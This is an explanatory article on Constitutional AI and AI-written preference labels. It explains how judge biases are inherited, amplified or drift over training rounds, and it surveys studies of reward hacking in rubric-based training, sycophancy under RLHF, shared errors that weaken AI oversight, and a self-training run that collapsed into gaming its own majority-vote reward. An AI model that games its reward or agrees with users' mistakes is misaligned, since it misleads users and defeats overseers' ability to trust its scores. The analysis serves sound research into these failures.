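# Bias amplification in constitution-based self-critique, and drift in AI-written preference labels

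## How a model comes to grade its own answers

Constitutional AI is a method of training language models in which a model does much of the judging that human raters would otherwise do, using a short list of written principles called the constitution. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the method in December 2022 in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues). Other developers have since adopted the idea, and some use a single model to both write and grade the answers. Whether the grades should be trusted depends first on which model grades which model's answers, and that has changed a good deal since 2022.

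Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text by training it on a very large collection of writing. This gives the model knowledge and fluency, but no settled disposition to help or to refuse. Developers usually add that disposition through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes RLHF in three stages. First, the model learns to imitate good demonstrations. Second, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and each comparison yields a preference label, a record of which answer is better. A separate model, the preference model (or reward model), learns from these labels to score any answer. Third, the policy (the model being trained) writes answers, the preference model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards answers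 that score well.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model called the judge compares or scores answers to produce synthetic preference labels. The steps after labelling can stay the same. Srivastava and Aggarwal class Constitutional AI as a specialised form of RLAIF. They also cover direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the labelled pairs without a separate preference model. The judge's labels matter at least as much there, since the policy learns from them directly.

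Bai and colleagues wanted a model to grade its own answers for practical reasons. RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of human labels, too many for anyone to read and summarize. A short list of principles is easy to read, and a developer who wants a different result can rewrite a sentence instead of commissioning new labels. They also complained that their own earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial topics because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

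### Critique and revision

The process begins with a helpful-only assistant, which Anthropic had trained by RLHF on human labels for helpfulness but not harmlessness. Such a model complies with nearly any request. In Bai and colleagues' example, someone asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends a made-up app called VeryEasyHack.

The training program then adds an instruction to the conversation to identify ways in which the last reply is harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. The same model writes a critique, saying that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The program adds a second instruction to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and the model writes a revision that advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble. The program keeps only the original question and the revision.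 These have the same form as the original exchange, so the cycle can be repeated, and Anthropic ran it four times on each prompt.

At this stage, a principle is a pair of instructions, one for the critique and one for the revision. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 of them. Many were quite general and similar to one another, while others targeted particular kinds of harm. The program drew one at random for each revision. They say they chose the principles ad hoc, for research purposes. They also put a few worked examples into the prompt because the model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision.

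Anthropic used 182,831 prompts. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of them to try to provoke harmful replies, and a pretrained model wrote the other 140,335 by imitating examples. With four revisions per prompt, this produced about 730,000 revised answers. Anthropic then fine-tuned a pretrained model on these answers, meaning it trained the model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. To keep the new model useful, Anthropic also included ordinary answers from the helpful assistant, two for each of 135,296 human-written prompts. The training set did not include the critiques, which may have been for the best, because they were often inaccurate even when the revision improved on the first answer.

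So the model that learns from the self-critique is different from the one that did the criticising. The new model learns to give, on its first try, the kind of answer that the helpful assistant reached only after criticism.

### From comparisons to a reward

Next, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each of the 182,831 prompts. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, a principle drawn at random from a second set of 16, and the two answers, labeled (A) and (B). One principle is to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The input ends with "The answer is:", and the feedback model continues from there.

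Suppose that (A) is a flat refusal to help with the wifi and (B) a refusal that suggests asking the neighbour for the password. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. The program takes the probabilities of the two letters and rescales them so that they sum to one:

q = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

If (A) has a probability of 0.15 and (B) has 0.45, with the remainder on other continuations, q is 0.25 and the label gives (B) a 0.75 probability of being better. This is a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only that (B) is better. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels, and suspected that this was because the model's probabilities were well calibrated. When a well-calibrated judge gives verdicts at 75 per cent, about three in four are right. The feedback model came reasonably close to that on comparison questions written by Anthropic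 researchers. The broader case for letting a model do the labelling rested on 438 such questions. Larger models answered them more accurately, and the trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would rival preference models trained on human labels.

The preference model turns labels into a reward. It usually gives each answer a score r and calculates the probability that (A) is better as 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. For a single soft label q, the best fit is a score gap of ln(q / (1 − q)), so in the wifi case (B) should outscore (A) by about 1.1. For a hard label, no finite gap is the best fit, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. The judge's confidence therefore affects how far apart the rewards are. Because each comparison came with a random principle, the preference model presumably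 learned something like an average of the feedback model's readings of all 16 principles.

The preference model's training set contained 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labelled by AI and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by humans. AI therefore produced about 57 per cent of the labels, including all of those on harmlessness.

Reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model. Anthropic used the earlier prompts plus another 965,442 model-written ones, which brought the machine-written share of the prompts to about 86 per cent. Anthropic added no new labels during this stage, so the preference model had to generalize from the old labels to the policy's new outputs. Bai and colleagues left updating the preference model with new AI labels as the policy changed for future work.

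Crowdworkers who compared the finished models found the resulting model less harmful than assistants trained on human harmlessness labels. But different instructions complicate the comparison. Anthropic had told these crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, and the people who labelled the older assistants' training data did not have that instruction.

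### Who judged whom in 2022

"The model judges itself" only partly describes this pipeline. Bai and colleagues attribute the harmlessness labels first to "the language model itself" and a few lines later to "an independent model".

In the critique and revision steps, the helpful assistant judged its own answer, although a different model was then trained on the result. In the comparison step, the feedback model was normally a pretrained model that had written neither answer. It was still not fully independent, because it and the pretrained model behind the policy both came from Anthropic's own series of models.

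In a variant of the method, the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing an answer. Anthropic used the helpful assistant as the judge, which reasons better in writing than a pretrained model does, and limited its overconfident probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent. But the helpful assistant had also written the revisions used to train the policy, so it was judging answers from a model it had helped to train.

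The preference model is the last point where a model's judgment enters the process, and the only one the policy interacts with directly during reinforcement learning. Human judgment still shaped the principles, the worked examples and all the helpfulness labels.

### Arrangements since then

Later developers have moved the judge both closer to the policy and further from it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, merged the two, as described in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). For general questions, where no program can check the answer, it followed "the constitutional AI approach" and used DeepSeek-V3's own votes as the feedback. Pooling several verdicts from one model evens out chance differences between them but doesn't remove any preference they share. DeepSeek credits the method with a significant gain in subjective evaluations.

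*AudioRSI* (2026), a system that reasons about sound, gives a simple example of such a reward. The policy writes several candidate lines of reasoning, and a copy of its weights compares them in pairs. Each candidate's reward is its average result, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, so a candidate that beats two rivals and ties with a third gets 0.83. As long as the verdict does not depend on the order of presentation, the two scores in each comparison add up to 1, so the group average is always 0.5, however good or bad the group is. The reward therefore ranks answers but does not measure progress, which requires a separate reward for reaching the correct answer.

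Anthropic has kept its basic idea and changed most of the rest. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) replaced the list of principles, runs to more than 20,000 words, and lists "several Claude models" among its authors. When Anthropic published it in January 2026, the company said that Claude uses it to construct synthetic training data for future versions, including "rankings of possible responses". A month later, on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), Askell said that during reinforcement learning one can give the model the full document and a couple of responses, ask which accords better with the constitution, let it think, and base the reward on its verdict. She did not specify whether the judging Claude is the version in training or an earlier one, so it is only safe to say that the judge is from the same model family.

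Text written by one model can also be used to train a later model without any preference labels. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes experiments in which it trains a base model on documents written by language models, including some documents about who Claude is.

A developer can instead use an unrelated model as the judge, usually in the hope that it is stronger, though it need not be the strongest available. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular question, and OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-mini judges the answers against it to produce the reward. The larger GPT-4.1 grades the final test, so the final grader and the training judge come from the same model family. A model can also interpret the constitution before the reward scores any answer. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 translates Claude's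 constitution into criteria with scoring scales, and AI feedback sets their initial weights.

The judge can also change during training. Moonshot AI reports in *Kimi K2* (2025) that K2 ranks its own answers to open-ended prompts by comparing them in pairs against several kinds of rubric, some written by human annotators. K2 may weigh these rubrics against its "internal priors", roughly the preferences it already has. Throughout reinforcement learning, Moonshot updates the judge with results from tasks that have checkable answers, expecting better judgment there to carry over to tasks such as creative writing. The method relies heavily on this transfer, because checking whether a proof is correct gives no evidence about what makes a good story.

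In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek drops the conventional preference model. On tasks that are hard to check, the policy network itself judges answers against a rubric, and reinforcement learning trains its judging and answering together. DeepSeek claims that this produces robust scores from a minimal set of human annotations because the model "leverages its own logic" to generalise from them.

The last two rows of the table also belong under the first heading, since in both systems the judge that changes is the policy.

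| Arrangement | Example | Judge | Other influence on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and judge identical | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | The model's own pooled votes | Constitutional inputs |
| Policy and judge identical | *AudioRSI* | Copy of the policy's weights | Reward for correct answers |
| Same family | Bai and colleagues | Pretrained model, or the helpful assistant | Principles; human helpfulness labels |
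| Same family | Anthropic | Claude, for future Claude versions | The 2026 constitution |
| Outside judge, often stronger | *Rubrics on Trial* | GPT-4.1-mini | Rubric from DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Judge retrained during training | *Kimi K2* | K2 | Checkable tasks; rubrics, some human-written |
| Judge retrained during training | *DeepSeek-V4* | The policy network | Rubrics; a few human annotations |

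Suppose a judge slightly favors long answers, a confident tone, or one side of a political question. Answers with that trait get better labels, and training makes the policy produce more of them. If the policy is also the judge, or becomes the next one, it may then favor the trait more strongly than before, and the next labels will push further the same way. The scores could rise the whole time while the labels moved away from what people would have chosen. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) warns of this danger when a solver and a writer of marking criteria share the same weights. The two could "co-adapt", which would inflate the scores without improving the work.

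## What amplification and drift mean, and how each could arise

The worry that a model's grades reinforce its own habits combines several claims. These claims have different causes, and any one of them can be true of a pipeline while the others are false. Suppose a model sometimes opens its answers with "Certainly", which makes them neither better nor worse. Call two answers an equal pair if they differ only in that one opens with "Certainly". An unbiased judge would pick the "Certainly" answer in half of all equal pairs.

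### What a judge's score contains

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

J = r + B + ε

J is the score that the judge gives an answer, r is the answer's true quality, B is the amount the judge's biases add or subtract, and ε (epsilon) is noise, meaning error with no pattern. Reward hacking here means that training raises B on average while r stays flat or falls. Nobody can observe r directly, so an auditor needs a substitute, such as careful human labels or the known answer to an arithmetic problem. "Bias" then means bias relative to that substitute.

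Noise mostly makes labels less informative. Suppose people prefer the better of two answers 75 per cent of the time, and a judge reproduces their labels but flips one in five at random. The better answer now wins 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65 per cent of the time. The preference model still learns to favour the better answer, but by a smaller margin. On equal pairs, "Certainly" stays at 50 per cent however many labels the judge flips. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of noise but not of B. In a small sample, though, noise can look like a leaning. A fair judge has a nearly one-in-five chance of picking "Certainly" in at least 55 of 100 equal pairs, but only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking it in at least 550 of 1,000.

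Inheritance means that the policy picks up one of its judge's leanings through the labels. A policy that moves from 50 to 52 per cent has inherited the leaning, but only weakly.

Amplification means that a bias is larger than in some baseline, so a claim of amplification has to name the baseline. If the baseline is the earlier policy, the trained model says "Certainly" more often than it did before training. If it is the judge, the policy is more biased than the model that labelled its answers. If it is the human standard, the policy is more biased than the people whose preferences the labels were supposed to reproduce. The last two comparisons are easy to get wrong, because 55 per cent is a share of choices for a judge but a share of written answers for a policy. The figures can be made comparable by having the trained policy label the same pairs.

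Label drift is a change between rounds in how the AI labels relate to a fixed human standard. If a judge's agreement with people falls from 85 to 75 per cent, its labels are drifting. A judge that agrees with people on 70 per cent of pairs in every round may be mediocre, but its labels are not drifting. This comparison only makes sense if the human standard stays fixed, and newly collected human labels may shift. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats changes in the raters' state as a source of bias that a reward model can learn and training can then amplify.

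### A leaning of 55 per cent, worked through

If the judge picks the response with "Certainly" in 55 per cent of otherwise equal pairs, a Bradley–Terry preference model gives that response about 0.20 more reward, which is ln(0.55 / 0.45).

The gap is the same whether the judge gives "Certainly" a soft label of 0.55 on every equal pair or picks it outright in 55 of every 100. But if the judge gives 0.55 every time and the program keeps only the more likely letter, "Certainly" wins every equal pair. This amplifies the judge's slight bias before training begins.

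Reinforcement learning usually looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(new policy, reference policy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage. β (beta) sets the price of moving: a small β lets the policy chase the reward, and a large one holds it near the reference. The best possible policy takes the reference's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(reward / β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. For two kinds of answer whose rewards differ by 0.20, this gives

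odds after = odds before × exp(0.20 / β)

where the odds are the share of answers with the habit divided by the share without it.

A policy that says "Certainly" in half its answers has odds of 1. With the same judge and labels, setting β = 1 raises the odds to 1.22, or 55 per cent of answers, which happens to match the judge's rate. Setting β = 0.1 raises them to 7.4, or 88 per cent of answers.

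If β stays at 1 and the developer trains in rounds, resetting the reference each time to the policy from the previous round, the odds are multiplied by another 1.22 every round. The habit reaches 73 per cent after five rounds and 88 per cent after ten, even though the judge never changes. If the developer instead keeps the original model as the reference throughout, the habit is at 55 per cent after the tenth round, the same as after the first.

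An experiment with repeated training shows a similar contrast. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) gave models traits such as superstitious optimism, then ran cycles of direct preference optimisation that always marked the newest model's answers as better than the initial model's. The traits could grow steadily, in some runs to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the last one's weights, but this growth mostly disappeared when each cycle started again from the initial model. Because the labels were fixed in advance to favour the newer model, the experiment is evidence about how training accumulates a leaning, not about whether real judges have one.

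Amplification is also far from automatic when a model trains on its own text without preference labels. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a proof by Ren and colleagues that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's prior biases if the model learns from examples roughly as a Bayesian reasoner would. Yet Roe and colleagues found that traits mostly persisted or faded under plain fine-tuning, and that only 12 of 270 trials with synthetic documents amplified them. They counted a run as amplification if the trait's score, at any point from the fourth cycle on, was at least 15 points out of 100 higher than the score of the model first given the trait. That threshold filters out noise in their scoring, but it would also exclude a gradual increase that stayed below 15 points.

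The worked example describes the best policy for the objective, which real training usually does not reach. The result also depends on how common the habit is at the start. If it starts at 1 per cent, the same reward gap with β = 0.1 raises it only to 7 per cent.

### Human labels with the same leaning

The arithmetic is the same whoever made the labels. If people chose "Certainly" in 55 per cent of equal pairs, the reward gap would again be 0.20, and with β = 0.1 the policy would reach 88 per cent. The policy would overshoot the human standard even though the labels matched it perfectly. So if a habit grows after self-labelled training, that alone is not evidence against self-labelling.

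The same mechanism appears in work on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that training on a reward increases a behaviour exactly when, among the starting policy's own answers, the behaviour goes together with larger values of exp(reward / β). (They use the letter β for the inverse of the quantity here.)

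They also show why an average win rate can mislead. Under light training, and if the preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model, whether the reward favours agreement with a user's mistake depends on the average log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the agreeing answer's win rate against one that corrects the mistake. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60 per cent of the time on nine such pairs and 1 per cent of the time on a tenth. An auditor who looked only at the average win rate, 54 per cent, would predict that the reward favours agreement, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so it favours correction.

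Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then drew N answers from a model and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts.

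They take their analysis as support for AI feedback, which might avoid the annotators' bias. That argument works only if the AI judge is less biased than the annotators, and a model trained on human writing and human ratings may well have learned the same bias.

### What self-judging adds

A model that judges its own responses could do more harm than a person who is equally biased on average, if it overrates things the policy already tends to do. Reward can only change how often the policy does something if the policy does it sometimes but not always. For example, a judge that overrates puns has no effect on a policy that never makes them. An overlap between the judge's errors and the policy's habits is more likely when both are the same model.

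Models do share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed 33 per cent of the time. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often.

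Kim and colleagues then had individual models grade the others. A judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated weaker models, especially those related to it. It also underrated stronger models, because it could not give credit for right answers to questions it had got wrong.

Using an unrelated judge may therefore help less than hoped. More accurate models had more errors in common, even across companies, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. But both results concern questions with a correct answer, and models might share factual mistakes without sharing stylistic preferences.

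If a policy makes the same mistake in every answer, both answers in each pair contain it, so preferring one over the other neither reinforces nor discourages it. Self-judging therefore leaves the mistake in place without amplifying it.

The other danger is that the judge changes along with the policy. Suppose, purely for illustration, that after the first round each new judge picks "Certainly" as often as the current policy says it. With β = 1, the share of answers containing the habit then grows as in the last column:

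| Round | Same judge, original reference | Same judge, reference reset each round | Judge follows policy, reference reset each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 55% | 65% | 69% |
| 4 | 55% | 69% | 83% |
| 5 | 55% | 73% | 96% |

A real judge might follow the policy less closely than this, or not at all. The last two columns are identical for the first two rounds, so a short trial could easily fail to show the difference.

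### Sharpening

From the second round on, each round squares the odds in the last column. Scoring two answers by the logarithm of the model's own probability for each would have the same effect. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) study this kind of self-reward and call the effect sharpening, meaning that training shifts a model towards answers it already rates highly.

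They ask why self-training should ever help, since it cannot create information that the model does not already contain. They answer that a model may rate a good answer highly and still seldom write it. Calculating the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer can be extremely hard. Training on highly rated answers teaches the model to produce on the first attempt what it could otherwise find only by sampling and comparing. The text of a constitution does add some outside information, but the judge's understanding of that text still comes from the model.

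Huang and colleagues tested the idea by drawing up to 50 answers to each question and keeping the most probable. This beat ordinary sampling on every combination of model and task. Fine-tuning Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on answers chosen this way raised its accuracy on a set of maths problems by about 19 per cent compared with its usual method of picking the most probable word at each step. In some other cases, more selection made results worse. Sometimes the model was too weak for its ratings to mean much, and sometimes the method favoured short answers, which tend to be more probable but leave out useful reasoning. Shortness then acts as a B term in the self-rating. Their theory also requires the model to give the best answer a reasonable probability, because otherwise that answer will hardly ever appear in the sample.

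Their main results concern probabilities. They note that the same framework covers verdicts from a model prompted to act as a judge, but they ran no experiments on such verdicts.

Sharpening helps if the model judges answers better than it writes them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this as the generation-verification gap, which is the average quality of the model's answers after it filters or reweights them using its own judgments, minus their average quality before. If 40 per cent of a model's answers are right, and 55 per cent of those that pass its own check are right, the gap is 15 percentage points.

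The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved about 9 per cent and had a gap of 17 points, while the smaller Qwen-2 models had almost no gap. On trivia questions, every Qwen-2 model had a gap below one point, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. *The Future of Facts* (2026) disputes the conclusion that factual tasks have no gap, and links the trivia result to facts with high coverage. It also mentions work on other kinds of tasks where models generate better than they judge.

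Even where there is a gap, it tends to close. Song and colleagues found almost none left on school maths problems after two or three rounds of self-improvement. The models also became less likely to find a correct answer in a large batch of attempts, which suggests that training had eliminated some rare but correct answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that an idealised version of the loop converges to a stable point, but the model can still give wrong answers there.

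When the model is confident in a wrong answer, sharpening makes it more confident in that answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses training in which an answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the majority of the model's own attempts. In the ideal case, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1 / β). With β = 1, support for an answer rises from 60 to 80 per cent in one round, whether or not the answer is correct.

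They also trained a small model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. On 22 of them, the model became more confident in its initial answer. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one from right to wrong. Training on six problems where the rewarded answers were mostly wrong still led the model to solve two problems it hadn't trained on, so reinforcing errors on some problems doesn't necessarily harm performance on others. The study by He and colleagues excludes self-rewarding on general tasks, so applying these results to a judge that reads principles is an inference. It is a reasonable one because that judge's confidence can also be misplaced.

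### Where drift comes from

Labels can drift because the judge changes and then labels the same pairs differently. This is always possible when the policy is also the judge, or when a developer updates the judge during training, as Moonshot does with Kimi K2.

Preference labels can also drift because the answers being labelled change. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a maths model on its own majority votes. When the model trained on a set of 17,398 problems, its accuracy on separate tests at first rose about as fast as it did with the true answers. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward the model gave itself rose sharply. By then the model was writing almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. The voting rule had not changed, but agreement between the answers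 now had little to do with whether they were correct.

A fixed judge may become less accurate even if the policy is really improving. Song and colleagues separately varied the model that wrote the answers and the model that checked them. The gap grew with a more capable checker and shrank with a more capable writer, whose errors were harder to spot. Anthropic's 2022 preference model was also a fixed judge of an improving policy during reinforcement learning.

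Finally, the judge's interpretation of the principles can change. A judge asked to pick the less harmful answer must decide what counts as harm, and retraining can shift that decision without changing its other judgments. The interpretation can also shift without retraining, if someone edits the worked examples in the prompt or if the policy starts writing answers that make a previously irrelevant phrase in a principle important. This kind of drift should occur mostly in pairs where the affected principle applies.

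Song and colleagues' design also helps to separate these causes. Suppose the old judge agrees with people on 80 per cent of the old pairs, the new judge agrees on 78 per cent of those pairs, and the old judge agrees on only 70 per cent of the new ones. The change in the answers then explains most of the loss of agreement. Rerunning both judges with the original prompt and comparing results principle by principle helps to show whether the reading of the principles has changed.

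### What would count as evidence

The claim that self-judging does special harm needs the strictest comparison. The control is a second run that starts from the same model and uses the same β and number of rounds, but gets its labels from people or an unrelated judge with the same measured bias. Finding a growing habit or a biased judge is not enough, because human labels can produce both.

| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against |
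|---|---|---|
| The errors are random noise | On equal pairs, the habit's share approaches 50% as the sample grows | The share settles somewhere else |
| The policy inherits the judge's leaning | Judges with opposite leanings push copies of one policy in opposite directions | The copies change in the same way under either judge |
| Training amplifies the habit against the earlier policy | The habit is more frequent after training, on the same prompts | Its frequency stays the same or falls |
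| Training amplifies the leaning against the judge | The trained policy picks the habit more often than the judge did, on the same equal pairs | It picks the habit as often or less |
| Training amplifies the leaning against the human standard | The trained policy picks the habit more often than people do, on the same equal pairs | It picks the habit as often as people do, or less |
| The labels drift | Agreement with a fixed human standard changes between rounds by more than chance | Agreement stays level, even if it is poor |
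| Self-judging does special harm | The habit grows more than in the control run | Both runs end at about the same rate |

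## What written principles settle and what they leave to the judge

A constitution is supposed to keep a judge's own biases out of the labels. How well it does this depends on how much of each verdict its principles determine.

Suppose someone has had a headache since yesterday and asks what to take. Answer (A) suggests paracetamol or ibuprofen at the dose on the packet, and says to see a doctor at once if a fever or a stiff neck develops. Answer (B) says that the assistant can't advise on medicines and suggests asking a doctor. A principle to choose the less harmful answer doesn't settle this pair. (B) can't recommend the wrong drug, but (A) may relieve the pain and mentions the danger signs, so the judge has to decide whether withholding advice counts as harm. Under a more specific principle, to choose the answer that avoids giving medical advice, almost any judge would pick (B).

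Suppose that under the general principle a cautious judge gives (B) a 0.70 probability of being better and a more forthcoming judge gives it 0.30, while under the specific principle both give it 0.95. If the program draws the two principles equally often, much as Anthropic drew from its 16 in 2022, (B)'s average label is 0.825 from the cautious judge and 0.625 from the other. Adding the specific principle halves the gap between the judges. But if most people would prefer (A), it also moves both judges' average labels further from the human standard.

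Specific principles also apply to fewer comparisons. The rule on medical advice doesn't help a judge compare two poems, yet Anthropic's 2022 format still required an (A) or a (B). The judge can give a soft label near 0.5 if it has no preference, but any preference it has for certain kinds of poems will affect the label.

### How much the text decides

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) sorts answer pairs by which answer each principle in a set favours. A pair shows consensus if at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other. It shows conflict if two principles favour different answers, and indifference if no principle favours either. The headache pair shows conflict under any constitution that asks a model both to be helpful and to refer people to experts.

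Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o apply 21 principles, one at a time, to pairs from two public collections of human safety preferences. The principles conflicted on 15 to 20 per cent of the pairs. They settled only some of the remaining 80 to 85 per cent, because none of them applied to the others. Rewriting the principles can improve this only to a limited extent. The researchers point out that more specific principles may reduce conflict but leave more pairs to which no principle applies, while adding principles tends to have the opposite effect.

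Judges also resolve the conflicts differently. The researchers inferred how each judge ranked the principles from its choices, then counted how many pairs of principles it ranked in the opposite order from the human annotators. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, GPT-4o reversed 35 per cent of the pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 53 per cent. A random ranking would reverse about half. On the other dataset, DeepSeek-V3 reversed only 16 per cent, so a judge that matches human priorities on one dataset may not match them on another. Two reward models that the researchers trained on the human labels reversed fewer pairs on the harmlessness data, 14 and 21 per cent, which suggests that labels can convey priorities that a list of principles leaves out.

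Even where the principles were in consensus, the human labels in the harmlessness data contradicted them 29 per cent of the time. Buyl and colleagues call such labels arbitrary, and *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests that the annotators misread or ignored the text. Both descriptions seem harsh, since the annotators had not been given these 21 principles and the consensus was GPT-4o's reading of them. GPT-4o departed from the consensus in under 1 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 16 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. Anyone who checks a judge against the same model's reading of the constitution should expect similarly inflated agreement.

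### Three judges, one specification

Even a longer text leaves room for judgement. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, contains detailed rules and worked examples. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave the whole document to three leading models of the time and asked them whether 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent of the answers as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 per cent and o3 35.5 per cent.

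Pairs of judges agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of the answers. Judges who flagged answers at random, at the same rates, would agree on about 52 per cent. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. The researchers had models write deliberately hard prompts that set two values against each other, so agreement on everyday requests is probably higher.

The researchers checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the text rather than carelessness. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 passed the answer because it contained no falsehoods, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out established theories breached the requirement of factual accuracy. In another case, a user asked for a great-grandmother's account of surviving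 the Holocaust to be rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model refused. Gemini approved, citing a passage that lets the assistant push back politely when a request runs against the user's interests, while Claude objected, citing a passage that lets users have their own material transformed.

Claude was the strictest judge overall, but not always. It accepted a simplified explanation of how banks assess loans, which o3 rejected for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice. A developer therefore can't correct for the choice of judge by subtracting a fixed amount of strictness. The choice can also have a large effect. Among the prompts on which OpenAI's models differed most, all five models' answers failed 9.7 per cent of the time by majority vote, but 49.4 per cent of the time if one judge's objection was enough.

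A specification can also leave a judge without a way to rank two answers that both comply with it. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some also suggested safer ways to stay protected, while others did not. The judges found all the answers compliant. If a labelling pair contained one answer of each kind, the judge would find no reason in the specification to prefer the more useful one and would have to rely on its own sense of a good refusal.

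Courts face the same problem. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that even precise rules become ambiguous when applied to new situations, and lists ways American law limits a judge's freedom: a hierarchy of laws, binding precedent and settled methods of interpretation. An AI constitution lacks the first two if it doesn't rank its principles or include decided cases. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes supplementing general principles with decided cases. For the headache pair, one worked example could settle what "less harmful" means for common medicines, but the AI judge would still have to decide which other pairs resemble it.

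*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, and keeping minority versions alongside the contested ones. The marks are meant to record disagreement among citizens, but a developer could also use them to decide which preference pairs people should label instead of the AI judge, such as those that depend on a contested provision.

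### Wording

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how closely individual principles reproduce human choices. They collected 185 principles from earlier AI research and psychology, and had Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, use each one to choose between two answers in 1,800 conversations. People had already chosen between the same answers. Of the model's 333,000 verdicts, 57.8 per cent matched the human choice, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

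One of the vaguest principles, to choose the response that "provides the better answer", did especially well on conversations about helpfulness, with a match of 68.5 per cent. Narrow principles urging caution about medical and financial advice each had a match of only 51.3 per cent across all the conversations. Most of those conversations presumably had nothing to do with medicine or money, so the judge had to choose on some other basis, as with the two poems, and the result was close to chance.

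Principles that described what an answer should contain matched human choices more often than principles that described what it should avoid. The odds of a match were 1.27 times as high, so if a negative principle matched 55 per cent of the time, a positive one would match about 61 per cent of the time. Kyrychenko and colleagues describe this as 27 per cent more likely, which overstates the difference. Principles about an action matched slightly more often than those about a trait, such as being reliable.

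However, these comparisons are between different principles, and the positively worded ones may also have differed in subject. Rewriting "avoid unreliable answers" as "choose the most reliable answer" might not bring the same gain. A fair test would have the same judge label the same pairs under both versions of each principle.

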